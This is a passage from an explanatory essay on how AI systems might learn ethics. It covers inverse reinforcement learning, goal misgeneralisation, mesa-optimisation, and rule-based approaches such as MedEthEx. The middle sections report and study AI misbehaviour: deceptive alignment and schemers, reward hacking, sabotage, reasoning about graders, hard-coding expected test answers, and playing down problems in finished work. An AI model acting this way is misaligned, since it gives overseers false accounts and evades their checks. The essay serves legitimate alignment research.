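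Less extreme cases are harder. Suppose the nurse sees well-spoken patients slightly sooner than equally sick patients who struggle to explain themselves. Perhaps she intends to go by need alone and has a bias she would regret. Or perhaps she gives some weight to social standing and acts on it competently. A system should correct for the pattern under the first account and deliberately continue it under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to Hume's point that facts about what is do not settle what ought to be. The designer has to make an ethical judgement to choose between the two accounts of the nurse, even if the choice appears in the software as a technical setting.

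### Wrong assumptions about people

A designer's model of how people turn wants into actions may be wrong. In an essay for the Alignment Forum, the machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans discuss several ways this can happen. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours might conclude that she wanted a walk. If a pilot hits back by reflex when someone attacks him, whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what happened in his head, which a recording doesn't show.

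They also ran a small calculation about a woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. One model assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After she had spent six days relaxing, it assigned a very high probability to the idea that finishing the task mattered less to her than avoiding the work. When she finished, that probability returned almost to its starting value, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gave too much weight to immediate comfort, never assigned a high probability to the idea that she did not care about finishing.

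A wrong theory of what someone wants can still predict her behaviour accurately. If she spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that she enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99% of her days. A theory that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could predict fewer days correctly. The first theory fails when a short cut to the goal appears, because it predicts that she will carry on with the boring work.

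Even a theory that correctly predicts behaviour in new situations may be wrong about what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many imagined circumstances, but it may still be false, because he could be addicted or in denial about the risks. This is their most serious example for anyone who hopes to learn ethics from conduct, since further tests of the same kind would keep confirming the wrong answer.

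Researchers have since tried to model particular failings. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some odd behaviour to imperfect memory and infers what kind of memory would explain it. Its model assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies drivers with limited attention. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can explain a drive across an ice patch by adding a bonus for ice to the driver's reward function, so a driver who didn't notice the ice could appear to like driving on it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed. Under that assumption, an observer would misread a trainee nurse whose early choices reflect inexperience.

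Each of these models removes one source of error, but the designer still has to decide which failings to include. How much the remaining errors matter depends on the method. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give mathematical conditions for the kinds of error each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes from their work that when the assumed model is wrong, the inferred reward function is almost always wrong too.

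### What extra information can recover

Many of the researchers who describe these ambiguities also look for ways to reduce them. Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. In their strongest version, the observer can decide where every action leads, and the method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The observer pairs the states and lets the demonstrator choose between the two in each pair, which halves the candidates for best state in every round. The same procedure finds the worst.
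2. Place the other states on the scale between them. In each state, the demonstrator can either stay or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. By adjusting the odds until she is indifferent, the observer learns how good the state is.

The observer can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows very slowly with the number of states. For 100 states, it would take about 7 rounds to find the best, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to place the rest to within 1% of the scale. Only the choice of units would remain unknown, unless the demonstrator is indifferent to everything.

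Amin and Singh also tried a weaker version in which the observer could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, their best result from 100 random mazes and a range of settings still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They found it effective to use a series of mazes, each chosen to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

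A second demonstrator can serve the same purpose as a second maze. Cao and colleagues consider two people who share a reward function but differ in patience or live in sufficiently different environments. Together, their policies determine the reward function up to an added constant. In the two-state example, suppose the odds that a demonstrator picks one action over another are *e* raised to the difference in value. With a discount factor of 0.9, going from state 0 to state 1 beats waiting by 0.9 under both the original and the shaped rewards, so she goes 71% of the time in either case and the observer can't tell which rewards she has. A less patient demonstrator, with a discount factor of 0.5, behaves differently under the two. Under the original rewards, going beats waiting by only 0.5, and she goes 62% of the time. Under the shaped rewards in the table, going beats waiting by 4.5, and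 she goes 99% of the time. A few dozen of her choices would show which set of rewards is right.

The two demonstrators or environments have to differ in the right way, which *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains in terms of potentials. If different shapings in the two environments can turn the true reward function into the same false one, the pair cannot show that it is false. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations combining the two policies are nearly redundant, small errors in the observed frequencies can become large errors in the reward function.

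Recent work focuses on how to choose environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the ambiguity left by a single environment depends on which features its possible routes can trade against each other. If an environment lacks the relevant trade-off, even unlimited feedback from it will not resolve the ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, which has two environments, only teaching in the first produces a reward function that works in both.

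In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then collect further demonstrations where these would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove guarantees about how well the result transfers to any new environment, with a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

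A designer may not need the exact reward function. The review of dynamic discrete choice cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward function can transfer to new environments without being fully identified, if the environments in the demonstrations differ enough. A designer could also keep several candidate reward functions and have the system act cautiously when they imply different actions.

All these results assume that the demonstrator is rational, or irrational in a known way, so they do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Their rational, anti-rational and indifferent nurses would also behave identically in every new maze. The experiments are also hard to carry over to ethics. Amin and Singh's second stage would require the nurse to choose between a certain delay for a patient and a gamble in which he might die. No hospital could arrange that choice, though it could ask her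 what she would do.

### Asking people what they prefer

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with pairwise comparisons, in which someone judges which of two courses of action is better. It takes a list of relevant values as given. Each value gets its own reward function, and each person gets a set of weights for how much each value matters to them. This is easier to inspect than a single score because a reader can see which values the system has given weight to.

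The method was tested on two simulated tasks, firefighting and choosing a route through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the route task, correlations between the values made their weights harder to learn. The 200 triage decisions also had correlated values. Comparisons can break such a correlation if someone thinks to ask about a case that separates the values.

*Supervised Reward Inference* addresses the planner instead, by learning from data how behaviour relates to reward, so its designers don't have to assume a particular bias. However, supervised learning needs examples where the reward function is already known. Researchers can choose the reward function in a simulation, but for a nurse, the obvious source is her own account of what she wants.

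What the nurse says is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and their theorem applies to spoken answers as much as to actions. To learn from the nurse's answers, a designer has to assume that they reflect her values, at least under good conditions. Steinhardt and Evans discuss one proposal for such conditions, which is to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. If Bob decided after months of reflection that he did not want to smoke, that decision would count for more than the thousands of cigarettes he had smoked. They consider it an open problem to turn this idea into a practical and safe algorithm.

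## The view that training can produce a different objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that a trained system might pursue something other than what people want, even if its designer knew what they wanted and could tell whether each action in training was right. Training adjusts a network according to the score its outputs receive. Two networks that produce the same outputs for different reasons receive the same score, so the score can't show which one has the right reason.

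Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible networks, and it may find a network that is also an optimiser. That network would choose its plans or outputs by its own internal objective, which nobody wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children. They don't expect the analogy to hold if examined closely.

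They also give a small example in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so an agent later placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors might pursue either goal. They are particularly concerned about a system that understands what its designers reward and does it only as a means to some other end, which they call *deceptive alignment*.

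### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent received 10 points for collecting the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

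An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes reach it by chance. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could simply reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

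Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some goal and by fixed reactions to whatever lay in front of it. They tested the method on paths they had generated in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's former location got a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random unless it happened to cross the old route got about 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

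The distinction affects which remedies make sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of the world and a faulty model of reward. A better model of the world would reduce the system's clumsy errors but could also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent, though that was still 2,000 of the 100,000 levels. The experimenters also knew to vary the coin's position. A designer with a new task may not know which of its constant features the system relies on. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurants for a woman's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic, and kept booking them after the pandemic began.

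### The partner who led the wrong way

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) introduced an agent whose training is the closest case to learning ethics from another's example. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, an expert bot often accompanies it and visits the spheres in the right order. The expert sometimes disappears partway through, so the agent has to remember the order. The agent gets a reward for each correct visit, a penalty for each wrong one, and nothing for following the expert.

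Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. In worlds with five spheres, over 100 random seeds, the agent kept following this partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information to detect that something was wrong. When they instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck. The misleading partner did more damage because the agent could still navigate.

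The agent's expert partner always visited the spheres in the right order during training, so following the partner and learning the right order led to the same behavior. In the same way, an assistant that trained beside good doctors could learn to agree with whichever doctor is in the room. However, the agent's designers had directed its attention towards the partner, partly by training it to predict where the partner was. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a system without that pressure would learn to follow.

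A language model made a similar mistake without any further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j + o − 6*. Each example had two unknowns, so the computer always asked for their values before answering. The prompt also told the model to give the answer once it knew every value. When the researchers asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", continuing the pattern in the examples despite the instruction.

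Even examples that distinguish two goals may not be enough. In another of their tasks, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then ran for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, although shields had never earned it any points. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen enough stretches without monsters to learn to stop.

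Shah and colleagues designed many of these cases to produce the failure, so the cases show that it can happen but not how common it is.

### How many objectives fit, and which one a network learns

It is a mistake to expect the failure on the grounds that the intended objective is only one of many that fit the examples and so must be unlikely. A toy case from Shah and colleagues can illustrate why. An assistant learns how Alice books flights from two of her past choices. It looks for weights on cost, number of stops and flying at night that predict what she chose. Alice dislikes all three, and stops most of all. Weights of −1, −5 and −3 describe her correctly. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict both choices just as well, but they imply that she enjoys paying more and flying at night.

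If the assistant drew each weight at random between −1 and 1, about 17% of the combinations would fit both choices. In roughly four-fifths of those, a higher price would count in a flight's favour. That fraction depends on how the weights are drawn, and it would fall to zero if the designer allowed only negative weights on price. Real networks don't get their objectives by random draw. Their inductive biases usually favour one outcome, but Shah and colleagues note that the concept of goal misgeneralisation can't be used to predict which.

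This objection removes the presumption that the wrong objective is likely. It also means that nobody can tell how large the risk is without studying what networks tend to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect objectives that pay off more often than the intended one to have an advantage, as simpler ones do. Two of their experiments show what agents favoured:

- They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Setting aside runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape.
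- Another agent earned points only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified system in which the starting point decides between policies that score equally well. The system is a mixture of fixed policies, and training changes only how much weight each one has. At each moment, training pushes policy *i* up or down by

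$$w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where *w* is its current weight, *r* is its average reward and *r̄* is the average reward of the whole mixture.

Suppose the hospital's assistant starts by acting on objective A (greatest need first) with weight 0.3, on objective B (avoid a recorded complaint) with weight 0.2, and on a policy that is always wrong with weight 0.5. On the 200 ordinary cases, A and B both earn 1 and the wrong policy earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Training pushes each one by its weight times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.15 for A, 0.10 for B and −0.25 for the wrong policy. This drives out the wrong policy, but it also widens A's lead over B, even though both earned the same reward. If B had started ahead of A, training would have widened B's lead instead.

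Barzdukas and colleagues also showed the effect on behavior in a small language model, which they trained to respond half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions marked "Distribution: A" and refused those marked B, while Bob did the reverse, though the two sets contained identical questions. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero because the model had become Alice, who refuses B questions, not because it had forgotten how to answer. Barzdukas and colleagues warn that natural failures may not look much like this, because they put both characters into the model themselves.

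### Signs in current language models

Work on language models has found that training can generalise in unintended ways. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation with *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly much more widely. The subjects that produced it include harmful advice and *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by a trick instead of doing the task. The effect is not fully reliable. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes work by Anthropic in which reward hacking led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. It also describes how the AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with other models and found consistent reward hacking but inconsistent wider misbehaviour.

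Those experiments used bad training data. Reward-seeking is closer to what concerns Hubinger and colleagues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a *reward-seeker* as a model that targets the judgement of whatever scores its outputs, rather than the behaviour its designers intended. It reports that versions of several leading models, saved during training, reasoned explicitly and without special prompting about what the grader would favour.

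Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this kind of reasoning, which they call metagaming, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. According to a passage quoted in *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, metagaming increased during a part of the training of OpenAI's earlier model o3 that aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a test of its alignment but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, when the intended behaviour is to refuse the dangerous ones. By the end of the training run, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers struggled to say whether the model believed it was in training.

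*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* expresses doubt that the published transcripts show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they do. The same page quotes a reply that metagaming is not harmful in itself and may be hard to classify as an end or a means. A model could think about its grader because it aims for a high score, or because the grader's likely view is a good clue to what an ambiguous task requires.

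### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a way to work out which motives training is likely to favour. Their behavioural selection model starts from *cognitive patterns*, pieces of internal processing that influence what a system does. Some patterns lead to actions that training reinforces, so they have more influence on the finished system. The model draws this as a graph of causes and effects, which in its simplest form is a chain:

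action → result of the task → reward → influence in deployment → whatever that influence brings about

A pattern that aims at any point on this chain could do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three main families that fit training about equally well. The triage examples here are invented:

| Family | What it aims at | Why it puts the sickest first in training | What could change in use |
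|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Influence in deployment, or something just before it, such as reward | Doctors score that choice highly | It neglects whatever nobody will check |
| Schemers | Something that influence would make possible later | The hospital will then deploy it | It acts on its own aim when it can |
| Kludges | A mixture of things earlier in the chain | Low blood pressure goes first, blue lips go first, and so on | It mishandles a patient whom none of its habits cover |

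The table omits the intended objective because it may score slightly worse. In CoinRun, an agent that sought the coin would have earned the maximum score. But if doctors sometimes approve a bad decision that comes with a confident explanation, an assistant that aims at their approval will score higher than an honest one. Scoring mistakes can therefore push training away from the intended objective, rather than merely failing to favour it.

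All three families do equally well, so other influences must determine which one training produces. Redwood Research calls these influences "implicit priors". A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also needs an extra step of reasoning, because it seeks selection only as long as that serves its long-term goal. If training never uses this condition, it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. This is informed guesswork about networks, and the counting objection applies here too, since three equally fit families need not be equally likely.

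A later clarification of the model uses reward hacking to explain why the family matters. If a general drive for reward causes the hacking, a more capable system could look for new and more drastic ways to get reward, but if the hacking is one of many habits tuned to the training tasks, the system is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

### Fitness-seeking

The fitness-seeking family contains further ambiguities of its own. A system could aim at the reward for a whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. It could also aim at the *return* on each action separately, which is the total reward from that action onwards, discounted by γ:

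$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode and γ is 1, every action has the same return, so the two aims lead to identical behaviour. Redwood Research thinks the second aim would be safer, because the model would choose each action only for that action's sake and have less reason to coordinate its actions in a long plan.

A third kind of fitness-seeker aims to remain in use, even if that means getting less reward now. Redwood Research worries that developers could create this kind by accident. If they notice a model grabbing reward and train against that behaviour, they may select for a model that hides it better.

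Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in 2026, claims that misbehaviour in current systems increasingly looks like fitness-seeking, though it is still somewhat incoherent. Its examples include writing the expected test answers directly into a program and playing down problems in finished work. The essay calls its analysis speculative and offers other explanations. For example, a model may do poor work where checking is difficult simply because training gave it little feedback there.

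According to the essay, most fitness-seekers will probably be safer than schemers, because they don't share a goal with one another and it often takes little to satisfy them. But it describes several ways they could still cause disaster. The most immediate is by doing work that looks good wherever someone will check it and is bad elsewhere. *the case for satiating cheaply satisfied ai preferences* considers a system with largely helpful motives whose drive to score well makes its safety research sloppy. Moral judgement would be vulnerable for the same reason, since a doctor reading the assistant's account of a difficult decision can check whether it is persuasive much more easily than whether it is right.

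### Motives that change after training

The behavioural selection model explains motives by what training reinforced, but people's motives also come from reflection and from other people. The later clarification acknowledges that the model leaves out these sources, and that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. It also predicts that motives will change during use as systems gain better memory, communicate more with other copies and learn as they go.

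Redwood Research gives a crude example of a trait that spread after release. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often referred to itself as "Mecha-Hitler" on X, which Redwood Research attributes to the trait passing from one exchange to others. It fears that an ambitious goal could spread similarly. One copy might adopt the goal by chance or while working on an ambitious task, then pass it on through shared memory.

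If motives change like this, an account of a system's objective that was correct when training ended would go out of date. The hospital would need to examine its assistant again after months of use. Reflection could also improve a system's motives. An assistant with a mixture of half-formed drives might think them through and settle on treating patients by need, but the selection argument gives no way to predict which drives would prevail.

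### Habits in place of an objective

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce a system that cares mainly about reward. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the button strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are about recognising and grabbing rubbish. If the robot were working in a blue room, nobody would expect it to start caring about blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to care about the button.

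Turner argues that training selects for high reward and equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as putting the rubbish away. Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example illustrates the same point, but Turner draws a more hopeful conclusion. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises his later argument against trying to capture everything people want in one formula and then making a system care only about that. He would rather have developers cultivate good drives directly.

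The later evidence of models reasoning about their graders counts somewhat against Turner's prediction, though he had allowed for exceptions. He wrote that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what writing sonnets and solving mazes have in common. He also said he had not analysed systems that start as language models. The models in which researchers later saw this reasoning had started as language models and been trained on a wide range of tasks.

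The CoinRun agent gives some support to the idea that a trained agent may have no single objective. Like many such agents, it had two parts: an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's objective, it would have stopped at the wall. Instead, it kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. Neither part was pursuing the coin, and the two did not share another objective.

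Hubinger and colleagues had also allowed that a trained network might have no internal objective. An observer can always describe the network's behaviour as serving some objective, but the same is true of a bottle cap, which has no internal objective.

If the hospital's assistant is like this, the question of whether it pursues objective A or objective B has no answer. It might prioritize patients by need when an ambulance arrives and by the risk of complaint when the waiting room is full. The hospital would then have to learn which habit operates in which circumstances, and good conduct in one would be weak evidence about another. The hospital would have less reason to fear a long-term plan, but the assistant could still leave an unconscious man with no relatives until last on a crowded evening.

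## The view that norms must be written down

If nobody can tell which habits a network has learned, a designer might prefer to keep the ethical rules outside it, where people can read them. Marcello Guarini's 2006 neural network illustrates the reason. He trained it on labelled dilemmas about killing and letting die, with various motives and consequences, and it then gave plausible verdicts on many cases it had not seen.

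Abel and colleagues report that Guarini's network was sensitive to the mix of examples, and that its verdicts were hard to explain because nobody could read its rules. The second fault makes the first harder to catch. If the network had learned a harsher rule for one actor, a designer who could read the rules would see it at once, but without readable rules she would find it only if she happened to test a pair of cases that exposed it.

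Guarini himself concluded that principles were needed as well as cases. People revise their moral views by comparing similar cases and asking which difference matters, and he argued that at least some of this reflection uses explicit rules. He added that a designer who builds a machine that cannot question its first lessons is assuming that all of those lessons are right.

### Learning rules that people can read

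A system can learn from cases and still store what it learns as rules. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, which does this with *inductive logic programming*, a technique that searches for logical rules that give the right verdict on every example.

MedEthEx deals with one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Philosophers supplied the duties but no procedure for deciding between them when they conflict, so the program learns one from cases on which ethicists agree.

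Someone first scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. In the invented cases below, the scores run from −2 to +2. Take a man who refuses antibiotics for a dangerous infection because he has misread the leaflet and thinks they will stop his heart. Trying again scores −1 for autonomy, +2 for avoiding harm and +2 for doing good. Accepting his refusal scores +1, −2 and −2. The table gives the first set of scores minus the second:

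| Patient | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the leaflet, refuses antibiotics for a dangerous infection | −2 | +4 | +4 | Try again |
| Understands everything, refuses the same antibiotics on religious grounds | −4 | +4 | +4 | Accept |
| Misread the leaflet, refuses a cream that would clear a mild rash sooner | −2 | 0 | +2 | Accept |
| Misread the leaflet, refuses an operation that would restore lost sight | −2 | 0 | +4 | Try again |

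The program could then build its rule as follows:

1. Start with the most general rule, "always try again". This is right for the first patient but wrong for the second.
2. Add the condition that the autonomy figure is −2 or higher, so the rule applies only if the refusal is not fully autonomous. This excludes the second patient but still gives the wrong verdict on the third.
3. Add the condition that the harm figure is at least 1. The rule now handles the first three patients but misses the fourth.
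4. Add an alternative for the fourth patient: the autonomy figure is −2 or higher and the figure for doing good is at least 4.

Under the rule, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do harm or give up a large benefit. The rule specifies which duty takes priority in which circumstances, and a doctor who disagrees can point to the clause she objects to.

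The four cases don't single out this rule. The alternative from step 4 fits all of them without the clause about harm. The two rules give different answers for a patient who misunderstands what a clean dressing is for and refuses one, at the risk of a mild infection. Here the figures might be −2, +2 and +2, so the longer rule recommends trying again and the shorter one recommends accepting the refusal. The examples are as ambiguous as they would be for a neural network, but because both rules are written down, an ethicist can see where they differ and decide that case.

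According to Anderson and colleagues, the dilemma allowed 18 combinations of the three duties, and MedEthEx needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the rest. Four is impressively few, but choosing the duties beforehand had already greatly narrowed what the system had to learn. The method also assumed that bioethicists agreed on the right answers. Such agreement, or such a short list of duties, is much harder to find outside medicine.

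The Andersons later extended the approach in GenEth, which also uses inductive logic programming to rank duties. On their project site, Machine Ethics, they date GenEth to 2012–14 and describe deployment as building a principle into a system so that it can "determine and defend ethically preferable actions". A network like Guarini's could determine an action but would not provide a principle to defend it.

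### What a record of behaviour leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that a system needs explicit norms even if it has good examples to learn from. Their target is the proposal to align machines with human values by inverse reinforcement learning. They say that people judge an act by four things that a record of behaviour does not contain, and their example of someone opening a fire hydrant can illustrate each:

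- **Intentions.** Onlookers interpret the act differently if she means to fight a fire or to flood the street.
- **Reasons.** She may want water from the hydrant in order to put out a fire, and want the fire out in order to save a house.
- **Norms.** People expect her to help in an emergency, but during a drought they may also expect her to save water.
- **Counterfactuals.** It matters what else she could have done, and whether she would have opened the hydrant on an ordinary day.

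Two opposite acts can also follow from the same norm. When a patient is in pain, one visitor calls a nurse and another rushes over to hold the patient's hand. A learner that records only movements gets contradictory lessons, since one visitor goes to the patient and the other turns away, but both acts follow the norm "attend to someone in pain". A system that had the norm could choose between them sensibly, for example by holding the patient's hand if it could find no nurse.

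Inverse reinforcement learning could handle this case if one of its features were "somebody is attending to the patient", because it would then assign both visitors the same reward. But either a person would have to supply that feature or the system would have to learn it, and a person who supplied it would be writing down most of the norm.

Arnold and colleagues also object that training on behaviour leaves no rule or value for anyone to consult or correct after a mistake. If a robot treads on a patient's foot while reaching for his hand, people will want to know what it was trying to do and will want it to stop before it makes matters worse. They may also want to change how it behaves next time. The objection is too strong for the simplest forms of inverse reinforcement learning, which return a short list of weights that a person can read. It applies better to a reward function stored in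 a large network.

### When the right act depends on what came before

Some norms are hard to express as a reward. Arnold and colleagues show this with an abstract three-state example that could describe a hospital porter robot. The robot carries samples from the ward to the laboratory and brings results back through the same corridor, so which way it should turn in the corridor depends on whether it came from the ward or the laboratory.

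A human porter demonstrates this perfectly. The learner then looks for a reward function that depends on where the robot is, what it does and where it goes next. Any such reward function has a best policy that always makes the same choice in the same place, so the robot would always turn the same way in the corridor. That would match the porter on only half of his trips, and choosing at random would do no better on average. If the robot always turned towards the laboratory, it would go back and forth between the laboratory and the corridor and never return to the ward.

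Arnold and colleagues accept that adding the robot's last stop to the description of its current state solves the problem when the designer knows which part of the past matters. But other norms depend on other parts of the past, such as a promise made last week. If the robot recorded its whole history, it would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned. It therefore needs a way to tell which histories are morally alike, and Arnold and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning can't provide one by itself.

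### The shop that catches few thieves

Arnold and colleagues also describe a simulated shop, in which an agent with 50 dollars finds a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to it. If the agent leaves without paying and the shop catches it, it loses 100. Let *q* be the chance that the shop catches a thief. The average payoffs are then

$$\text{buying: } 60 - 30 = 30 \qquad\qquad \text{stealing: } 60 - 100q$$

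Leaving aside a cost of 0.1 for each step spent in the shop, stealing pays better whenever *q* is below 0.3. With *q* at 0.1, it pays 50 on average. (This assumes that a thief who is caught keeps the trinket's value, as the list of rewards implies. If the shop takes the trinket back, the threshold falls to about 0.19.)

An agent trained on these rewards in a careless shop will learn to steal, and so will a second system that learns from its behaviour. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 only lowers the threshold, and stealing still has the higher expected reward if *q* is below 0.03. A rule against leaving with unpaid goods removes the option to steal, whatever the chance of getting caught.

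Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that bad examples are a problem for every method that learns by watching. If MedEthEx had learned from thieves, it would have produced a thief's rule, such as "take it if the guard is away", but the shopkeeper could have read that rule and struck it out. Arnold and colleagues think a system that learns by inverse reinforcement learning is difficult to correct by other means, such as talking to it, because the method is opaque.

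### Learned constraints in a separate module

Arnold and colleagues consider it intractable for programmers to write all of ethics by hand, so they propose a hybrid in which norms are logical statements and the agent uses reinforcement learning to search for the most rewarding behaviour among the options that best satisfy them. In their 3-by-3 grid, an agent can finish on either of two squares. The upper-left square is easier to reach and may give more reward, but a norm forbids it, so the agent learns the route to the other one. The agent also doesn't have to learn the norm by trial and error, which matters when an error could mean stabbing someone.

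Such a system could get its norms by translating spoken instructions into logic. It could also infer them from examples, by looking for a small machine with memory that accepts good sequences of acts and rejects bad ones. For the hospital porter, this machine would only need to store whether the robot last visited the ward or the laboratory. Arnold and colleagues call this kind of inference challenging.

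Later hybrids learn constraints from demonstrations but keep them separate from the task. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses Pac-Man, a video game in which a character clears a maze of dots while ghosts chase it. Certain capsules temporarily frighten the ghosts, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers decided that eating ghosts was wrong but conveyed this only through 100 demonstrations from a program that avoided ghosts and, to imitate human error, made a random move 3% of the time.

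The system has three parts:

- A *reward policy*, trained on the ordinary game. It averaged 1,676 points over 100 games.
- A *constraint policy*, trained on a reward function inferred from the demonstrations, which included a heavy penalty for eating ghosts. It averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts a game. Without eating ghosts, no player could have scored more than 1,370.
- An *orchestrator*, which picks one of the two policies at every step.

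The orchestrator learns from a score that combines both aims:

$$\lambda\,(r_C + \gamma V_C) + (1-\lambda)\,(r_R + \gamma V_R)$$

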